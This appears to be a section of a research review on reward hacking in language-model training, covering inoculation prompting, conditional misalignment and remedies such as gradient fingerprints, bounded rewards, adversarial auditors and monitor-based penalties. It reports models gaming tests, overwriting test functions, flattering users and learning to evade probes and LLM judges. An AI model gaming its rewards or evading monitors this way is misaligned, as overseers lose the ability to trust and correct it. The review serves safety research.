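*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation differently, as a way to keep the faulty part of the reward from shaping a model's behaviour in use. On this account, training ties the exploit to a special prompt that users never send. The behaviour may still be there and could reappear in response to a similar prompt.

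### Does the wording matter?

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether any extra sentence in training would work, as it would if inoculation worked only because training and later use had different prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Python programs that hard-coded the expected value to pass the one visible test. Some training prompts asked for this, for example by requesting code that works "only" on the given test. At evaluation, the researchers removed the request and counted a solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests.

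All four inoculation prompts led to more correct programs and less gaming than training without one. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so changing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the result.

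Tan and colleagues found the same in their insecure-code experiment. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a closely matched one that only said the model writes code did not. In another experiment, they taught a model to associate a name with a habit, such as "Alice" with capital letters. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it, so the effect depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

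The evidence that inoculation prompting works by reducing surprise is weaker. If it does, prompts that make the untrained model misbehave more should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much a prompt elicited misbehaviour and how well it inoculated, in four comparisons. But in the experiment with Qwen2, the inoculation prompts worked even though none of them made the untrained model hack at all. They may have raised the probability of hacking by too little to show up in samples, but such a small increase could not have reduced the surprise by much.

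Small changes in wording can also strongly affect how well inoculation works. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned another model on mathematics problems in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

All of these experiments used fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the prompt also changes which answers the model produces, and Jose and Stastny point out that inoculation can make a model learn to hack sooner.

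### What a model has read about hacking

An inoculation prompt works during training, so only a developer who controls that training can use it. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could prepare a model before reinforcement learning. They had language models generate roughly 56,000 articles and other texts (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. They trained Llama on these texts, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt.

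The documents worked by the usual checks, as the model described reward hacking favourably, argued for it in debates and rated its own hacks more highly. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents.

Some of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model do worse on the blackmail test. But the gap remained when the researchers left that test out of the score. They suspect that the documents, although they praise hacking, strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. One document opens with a cautionary story about a game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points.

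Results from a second set of documents support the idea that the effects of learning to hack depend partly on how a model's training documents describe hackers. These documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not make. Neither training on the documents nor reinforcement learning changed the model's answers to ethical questions much on its own, but together they made the model significantly more likely to reason from consequences.

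The version of MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment that used documents is harder to interpret, because the documents may have taught the model more than how to hack. Jose and Stastny report that one of Anthropic's document collections, which linked hacking with misalignment, increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning unless 99% of the training text was about other things. But documents are not necessary for the effect, since misalignment also rose in Jose and Stastny's first five runs, which used only hints in the prompt.

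The hints could also matter. A prompt that describes several exploits presents them as one kind of behaviour, which may help the model connect them with what it has read about cheating. A model that found the exploits by trial and error might instead learn them as unrelated tricks. Experiments that supply the exploits can't show whether this difference exists.

### Different models, different results

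Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, and results from other models are less consistent. They note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested. This result is hard to interpret by itself, because inoculation has little to prevent if hacking causes little misalignment.

Whether a model trained on some exploits goes on to use others depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked the new problems more often, whether or not they were prompted to. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when prompted, so they seem to have become better at hacking without becoming more inclined to do it.

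Measurements inside a model also hint at how gaming could spread. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B as it worked on programming problems with faulty tests. They compared its internal activity in passages where it turned to hacking and passages where it declined. The difference gave a direction in the model's internal space, and the words most closely associated with the hacking end included "trick" and "disguised". Steering with directions found in coding tasks also reduced hacking in tasks written in ordinary language.

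This suggests that the model uses some of the same internal features when it games coding tasks and other tasks. If so, training that strengthens those features in one setting could affect behaviour in the other. But Meek and colleagues did not train the model to hack, so their experiment doesn't test whether this happens. It also looked only at links between forms of gaming, so it doesn't show whether gaming is linked to malice.

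### Clean test results and hidden triggers

The choice of evaluation can hide emergent misalignment as well as exaggerate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and other bad examples, and applied measures meant to prevent emergent misalignment. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then added something resembling the training data to the prompt.

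| Training | Added to the test prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | An answer template that looks like code | 22% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | An answer template that looks like code | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 on another model's false trivia answers, with inoculation | The inoculation prompt | 22% |
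| GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers, with inoculation | The inoculation prompt | 12% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It fits the account in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, in which inoculation ties bad behaviour to a kind of prompt instead of preventing it. A developer could avoid the exact inoculation prompt after training, but similar ones may be harder to avoid. In one experiment, the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led to misaligned answers. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model.

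None of these experiments used reward hacks or reinforcement learning. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' training, models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning first, and both differences may help. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false trivia answers, only the exact inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, not harmless variants of it. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. Adding written reasoning to another model's answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

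MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a related pattern in one of their own models, which was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human preferences. A low misalignment score on ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence that learning to hack had no wider effect, especially if those conversations look nothing like the coding tasks on which the model learned to hack.

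## How can gaming be detected and reduced during training?

A model that has learned to game its reward can look normal on later tests, so developers have good reason to look for gaming during training. When they find signs of it, they can change the reward, change which answers the model learns from, or intervene in its internal activity.

### Checking with a second evaluator

The simplest check is whether the reward keeps rising after a gold score, such as the judging panel's grades for medical answers, has stopped rising.

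In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much such a check can help. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO against a reward model and evaluated ten copies of the policy saved at regular intervals. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each copy's answers with the starting model's. On a separate benchmark that adjusts for length, the best copy from ordinary PPO won 70.5% of comparisons with the starting model. The last copy won 0.1%, and its answers were more than twice as long as the starting model's.

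DeepSeek-V3 both chose the best copy and judged it on the benchmark, so the 70.5% may be slightly too high. But choosing among ten copies gives far less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors than thousands of training updates would.

A second evaluator of this kind shows when to stop a run. Most other remedies also require identifying which individual answers are hacks. For some loopholes, a developer can do this by changing the prompt. Suppose a mathematics problem carries an ID number that happens to be its answer. If the model is right with the true ID and wrong with a false one, it was copying the ID. This counterfactual test is accurate, but it works only for loopholes the developer already knows about. Developers also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal hacks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a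 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models often exploit a reward without saying so.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for hacks in the model's gradients. For a given answer, the gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. They suspected that copied and properly derived solutions would pull the weights in different directions, even if the two read alike. Their method, GRIFT, has five steps:

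1. Select the five layers of the model whose output differs most from that of the layer before.
2. Attach a small set of extra weights to those layers and compute the answer's gradient for these weights only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale it so that only its direction matters. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints of many answers into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm.
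5. Have a strong language model read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decide which group contains the hacks.

An answer's score then depends on which group's centre its fingerprint is closer to. Unlike the index built on InfoRM, the method doesn't need a special reward model.

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and on multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. GRIFT scored about 80 out of 100 on both the programming problems and the logic questions. TRACE, an earlier method that checks how early in a solution the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60 on both.

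The logic result measures something slightly different from the other two, because its prompts contained no leak and a "hack" meant a correct choice with faulty reasoning. Many of these answers may have been honest attempts that happened to reach the right letter.

GRIFT also assumes that hacks and honest answers form two groups of reasonable size. It did worse when more than 90% of the mathematics answers were hacks, and when a third group appeared in the logic answers. The labelling step is also fairly rough. On code, the language model labelled as honest 94% to 100% of the answers it read in the better group. The counterfactual test put that group's honest share at 55% to 59%, compared with about 9% in the other group. The fingerprints do partly separate hacks from honest answers, but a developer who trusted the better group would still be training on many hacks.

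The method may also be slow. The paper lists an average run time of 2.8 minutes per sample. If a sample is one answer, checking one answer to each of the 24,379 mathematics training problems would take almost seven weeks on the same hardware.

### Averaging several reward models

Ensembles are one of the older ways to reduce gaming by changing a language model's reward. A developer trains several reward models separately and averages their scores. If an exploit scores 10 under one of four models and 0 under the others, its average is only 2.5. Rubric Dropout similarly depends on an exploit not satisfying every version of the reward.

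Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't help when the models share a mistake, for example when they all learned from the same raters to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Later results are consistent with that conclusion. Beigi and colleagues tested an ensemble and InfoRM in the same comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ensemble reduced the sycophancy rate after training from 67.6% to 49.8%, still well above the 34.1% before training. The model's helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 66.9. On programming, the share of solutions that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 40.6%, while the pass rate on hidden tests changed little, from 37.1% to 36.5%.

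In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with WARM, which merges several reward models into one, still won 60.7% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but its win rate fell over a second pass.

### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues kept the reward model as it was and changed how its score enters training. In their runs, several methods began to fail at about the same point, when the average score reached roughly 6. They concluded that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then flatten. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the score r with

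r_PAR = (1/M) · Σ σ( r − r_ref,m )

The sum runs over M reference answers to the same prompt, r_ref,m is the reward model's score for the m-th reference, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each term is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to that reference. Fu and colleagues used ten references by default but found that one was enough and that results were much worse with none.

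An answer that scores the same as its reference earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores 3 points higher earns 0.95, and one that scores 6 points higher earns 0.998. The first three points add 0.45 to the reward and the next three add only 0.045, so the policy gains little by pushing the score into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

PAR narrows the gap between the highest-scoring answer and the others, but the same answer still scores highest. In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred is an exploit with a score of 10, and exploits make up almost all answers after training when the raw score is the reward and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1. Suppose the reference is a typical answer with a score of 0. Under PAR with β at 0.2, exploits would make up about 7% of answers after ideal training, and mean quality would be about 0.72. With β at 0.1, exploits would make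 up about 21%. Best-of-n sampling would select the same answers with or without PAR.

After one pass through about 33,000 training examples, the results on the length-adjusted benchmark were:

| Method | Last copy of the policy | Best copy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Reward clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
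| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The second row shows that a limit alone is not enough. That limit follows the running average, so it rises with the scores. The third method worked for one pass but not two, whereas PAR's win rate stayed high throughout the second pass.

The last column matters as much as the middle one because PAR gave the developers much longer in which to stop training. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it did not produce a better model than ordinary PPO stopped at the right moment. The extra time is useful when checks are infrequent or the second evaluator is expensive, but less useful to a developer who can test many copies of the model.

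These results may also depend heavily on PPO. Fu and colleagues think large rewards disrupt the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and they saw no hacking when they switched to GRPO, which has no such network. Under GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the unmodified reward, and only late in training. ODIN also did surprisingly badly here. Its final checkpoint won no comparisons, although its designers had reported good results elsewhere. The main results cover one small model and don't show how much performance varies between runs with different random seeds.

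The paper proves that the logistic function gives the least noisy updates among unbiased rewards, where "unbiased" means matching the reward model's own preferences on average. The theorem concerns the stability of training and doesn't cover errors in those preferences.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

A bound applies to every high score, whether or not the answer is an exploit. Beigi and colleagues try to reduce the reward only for exploits, using a method they call Adversarial Reward Auditing. Before training the real policy, they train two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when A is low, so it must keep finding exploits that the Auditor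 doesn't yet recognise. These exploits become new training examples for the Auditor.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit. To choose the examples, the method gives each one a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the answer looks like a better version of what people wanted. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the answer is a likely exploit.

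The real policy then trains with PPO on a gated reward:

R_gated = R · A^γ

Here R is the reward model's score, and γ sets how severe the gate is. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ at 2, answers with those estimates would keep 79% and 4% of their reward, respectively. The formula works as intended only if rewards are positive. If an exploit scored −2, the same gate would raise its score to about −0.09. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero point, so developers have to choose one with this in mind.

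For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Measure | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | PPO, gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length in tokens | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

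The middle column helps explain the gain. Simply retraining the reward model on the Hacker's discoveries removed much of the gaming but lowered helpfulness by almost nine points. The gate removed more of the gaming and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. The other two models in the study showed the same pattern.

These figures come from the method's own designers, who list three seeds but don't show how much the results varied between them. The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82, meaning it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the reported error rates of 4% to 9% at the chosen settings, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for each kind of hacking. The two sets of figures must come from different answers, and the error rates probably come from easier ones.

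An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helps less with very different ones. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy roughly halved answer length in the test of length bias, but it reduced gaming in programming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. One trained on programming reduced it to 19.6%. Developers therefore need a Hacker that finds the kinds of exploit their policy will later find. They also need access to the reward model's internal activity. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

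The Auditor doesn't change while the real policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue, plausibly, that an ordinary policy should be less of a threat because the Auditor has already faced a model trying to evade it. But the gated reward still reinforces any answer the Auditor wrongly accepts, so a long training run could find exploits that the Hacker missed.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

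Another approach intervenes only when a monitor, a program or model that looks for hacks, flags an answer. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of such interventions, compares two ways of handling flagged answers. A penalty subtracts from the answer's reward, while screening removes the answer from the group so that it doesn't affect the update.

Suppose GRPO draws four programs for one problem, a correct program earns 3 points, and the penalty is also 3. The monitor has flagged the one hack. The table gives each program's reward and, in brackets, its gap to the group's average:

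| Program | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 (+1.5) | 3 (+2.25) | 3 (+2) |
| Hack | 3 (+1.5) | 0 (−0.75) | removed |
| Wrong | 0 (−1.5) | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−1) |
| Wrong | 0 (−1.5) | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−1) |

Without an intervention, the training update reinforces a hack as much as a correct program. Penalising hacks makes them less likely, while screening them out only stops rewarding them.

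The benchmark's policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which worked on medium and hard programming problems. Its code could replace the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never mentioned this. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of answers. Within about 100 steps of GRPO, every run without an intervention had learned to do so, and after training the model did it on about 79% of problems.

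With a perfect monitor, which had access to the real test results, a penalty reduced the gaming rate to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both policies also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some gaming remained under screening because the policy kept writing its own test functions alongside correct solutions. Screening did not remove those answers, and the policy came to write such functions more often.

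Real monitors are less accurate. The benchmark tested a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, and an LLM judge. It ran each combination with three seeds:

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | No run learned to hack | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack |
| LLM judge | Some protection, clear loss of coding skill | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack |

The judge was right about only half the answers during training. It still gave some protection when used as a penalty, because it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks and its mistakes were mostly false alarms. But false alarms take reward away from the policy for honest work. At the same monitor strength, policies trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. In the same benchmark, inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely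 from run to run.

Screening can also fail suddenly. If a poor monitor discards half of the answers, a few missed hacks make up a much larger share of what remains. Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so those hacks can dominate the update.

Wang, Pham and colleagues used GRIFT for a one-off version of screening. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers, kept those with correct results, removed the suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows true accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B:

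| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No loophole in the prompts | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Loophole, full training | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Loophole, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on answers filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

Much of the benefit in mathematics came from stopping early. GRIFT then closed 37% of the gap between the early stop and training without a loophole in mathematics, and 22% in code. Accuracy on prompts that leaked the answer fell from 49.5% to 32.8% in code, which suggests that the model relied less on the leak, but rose slightly in mathematics, from 42.0% to 45.7%. The comparison with TRACE in mathematics depends on about nine of the 440 test problems, and the paper does not report variation between seeds for these training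 results.

### What more seeds revealed

Three runs are too few to show that an intervention is reliable. If 30% of runs would end in hacking, three in a row would still be clean about a third of the time, and ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended the benchmark to ten seeds and doubled the length of the programming runs to 400 steps. They counted a run as hacking if it produced more hacks than correct programs or if its answers had largely broken down. Most runs with penalties from a probe or an LLM judge still ended in hacking. The policies trained with the judge were only slightly better at programming than the model before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

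The two probes had different training data, which may explain why this result differs from the earlier one, where the probe prevented hacking in all three runs. The earlier probe was trained on hacks of the same loophole. Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other datasets, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know in advance which loophole a policy will find. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking well.

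Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Their explanation of when such a monitor works is a comparison of average rewards. A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for running at all, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor is right with probability a, and the policy solves a share s of problems honestly, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

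With monitor accuracy a at 0.9 and solve rate s at 0.35, roughly the rate at which hacking usually started, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The two earn the same when a = 1 − s/2, so the accuracy needed to keep hacking from earning more falls from about 83% at a solve rate of 35% to 65% at a solve rate of 70%. This fits another of their findings, that adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking with and without a monitor.

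The calculation doesn't fully explain the results. By that calculation, a monitor that is right 70% of the time should make hacking the better choice at a 35% solve rate. But simulated monitors with that accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge, which were measured to be at least as accurate.

A policy can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but a real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, and training makes the answers it misses more common. Wong and colleagues found that policies learned to evade both the probe and the judge in this way, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. There were hints of the same effect in the smaller benchmark, where monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over the course of the runs that ended in hacking.

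Monitors that acted more often or imposed heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but policies were also more likely to learn to evade them, because more of the reward then came from the monitor. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning before answering helped one judge and harmed another.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the policy answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time, and it can earn partial reward by agreeing with them. In the other, it writes short biographies and can earn more reward by inventing facts. In both tasks, better-designed monitors improved on the simple versions, and some brought hacking back to its level before training.

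### Intervening in internal representations

A probe takes its input from the same network that training is changing. To measure how much this undermined the probe, Wong and colleagues used it to score the same answers twice, once from the trained policy's internal activity and once from the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 1, and they call the difference between the two representation drift. A negative value means that the probe rates the answers as less suspicious when it uses the trained policy's activity.

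| Probe | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other datasets | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on this loophole, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on this loophole, same seeds as its training data | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The middle row is the most worrying. In those runs, the probe suppressed hacking and the policy's answers gave no obvious reason for concern, but the probe had become less able to recognise a hack. Other tools that read the model's internal activity might lose accuracy in the same way. The last row shows that drift is avoidable, but only in the very narrow case where a developer lets a run go wrong, trains a probe on its hacks and then repeats the run with the same seed.

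Earlier work had found such changes when the probe was the main part of the reward or when training adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's score. Wong and colleagues only added a probe-based penalty to the policy's usual reward, which is how a developer would most likely use a probe.

A developer can also change a model's internal activity directly, as Meek and colleagues did to steer Qwen3.5-27B away from hacking. Steering doesn't depend on a detector that the policy is rewarded for evading. But they steered a finished model. If developers steered a model throughout training, hacking would still earn reward, and the policy might learn to hack in ways the steered direction doesn't capture.

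### The remedies side by side

The table lists remedies by the point at which they act. The remedies can't be ranked by their figures, because the experiments use different definitions of gaming and different models or training lengths. However, two pairs of rows each come from a single experiment: the ensemble and adversarial auditing, and the penalty and screening that use the probe trained on the same loophole.

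| Remedy | Acts on | Test-bed | Effect on gaming | Effect on capability | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | Sycophancy 67.6% → 49.8%; gamed tests 56.9% → 40.6% | Helpfulness 79.2 → 66.9; hidden tests 37.1% → 36.5% | Three listed, no spread shown |
| PAR | Reward | Gemma2-2B, PPO | Win rate of last copy 0.1% → 70.8% | Win rate of best copy 70.5% → 69.4% | No spread shown |
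| Adversarial auditing | Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | Sycophancy 67.6% → 36.4%; gamed tests 56.9% → 18.4% | Helpfulness 79.2 → 78.6; hidden tests 37.1% → 38.4% | Three listed, no spread shown |
| Penalty, probe trained on the same loophole | Update | Qwen3-4B, GRPO, 200 steps | 79% → 0% | About 2 points below screening, averaged over monitors | 0 of 3 runs hacked |
| Screening, same probe | Update | Qwen3-4B, GRPO, 200 steps | Prevented in most runs | Smaller loss than with penalties | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
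| Penalty, probe trained on other data | Update | Qwen3-4B, GRPO, 400 steps | Little protection | Slightly below the untrained model | Most of 10 runs hacked |
| One-off filtering with GRIFT | Update | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Accuracy with leaked answers 49.5% → 32.8% | True accuracy 19.6% → 23.3% | No spread shown |
| Steering | Internal activity | Qwen3.5-27B, no training | Reduced, including outside coding | Not tested during training | Not applicable |
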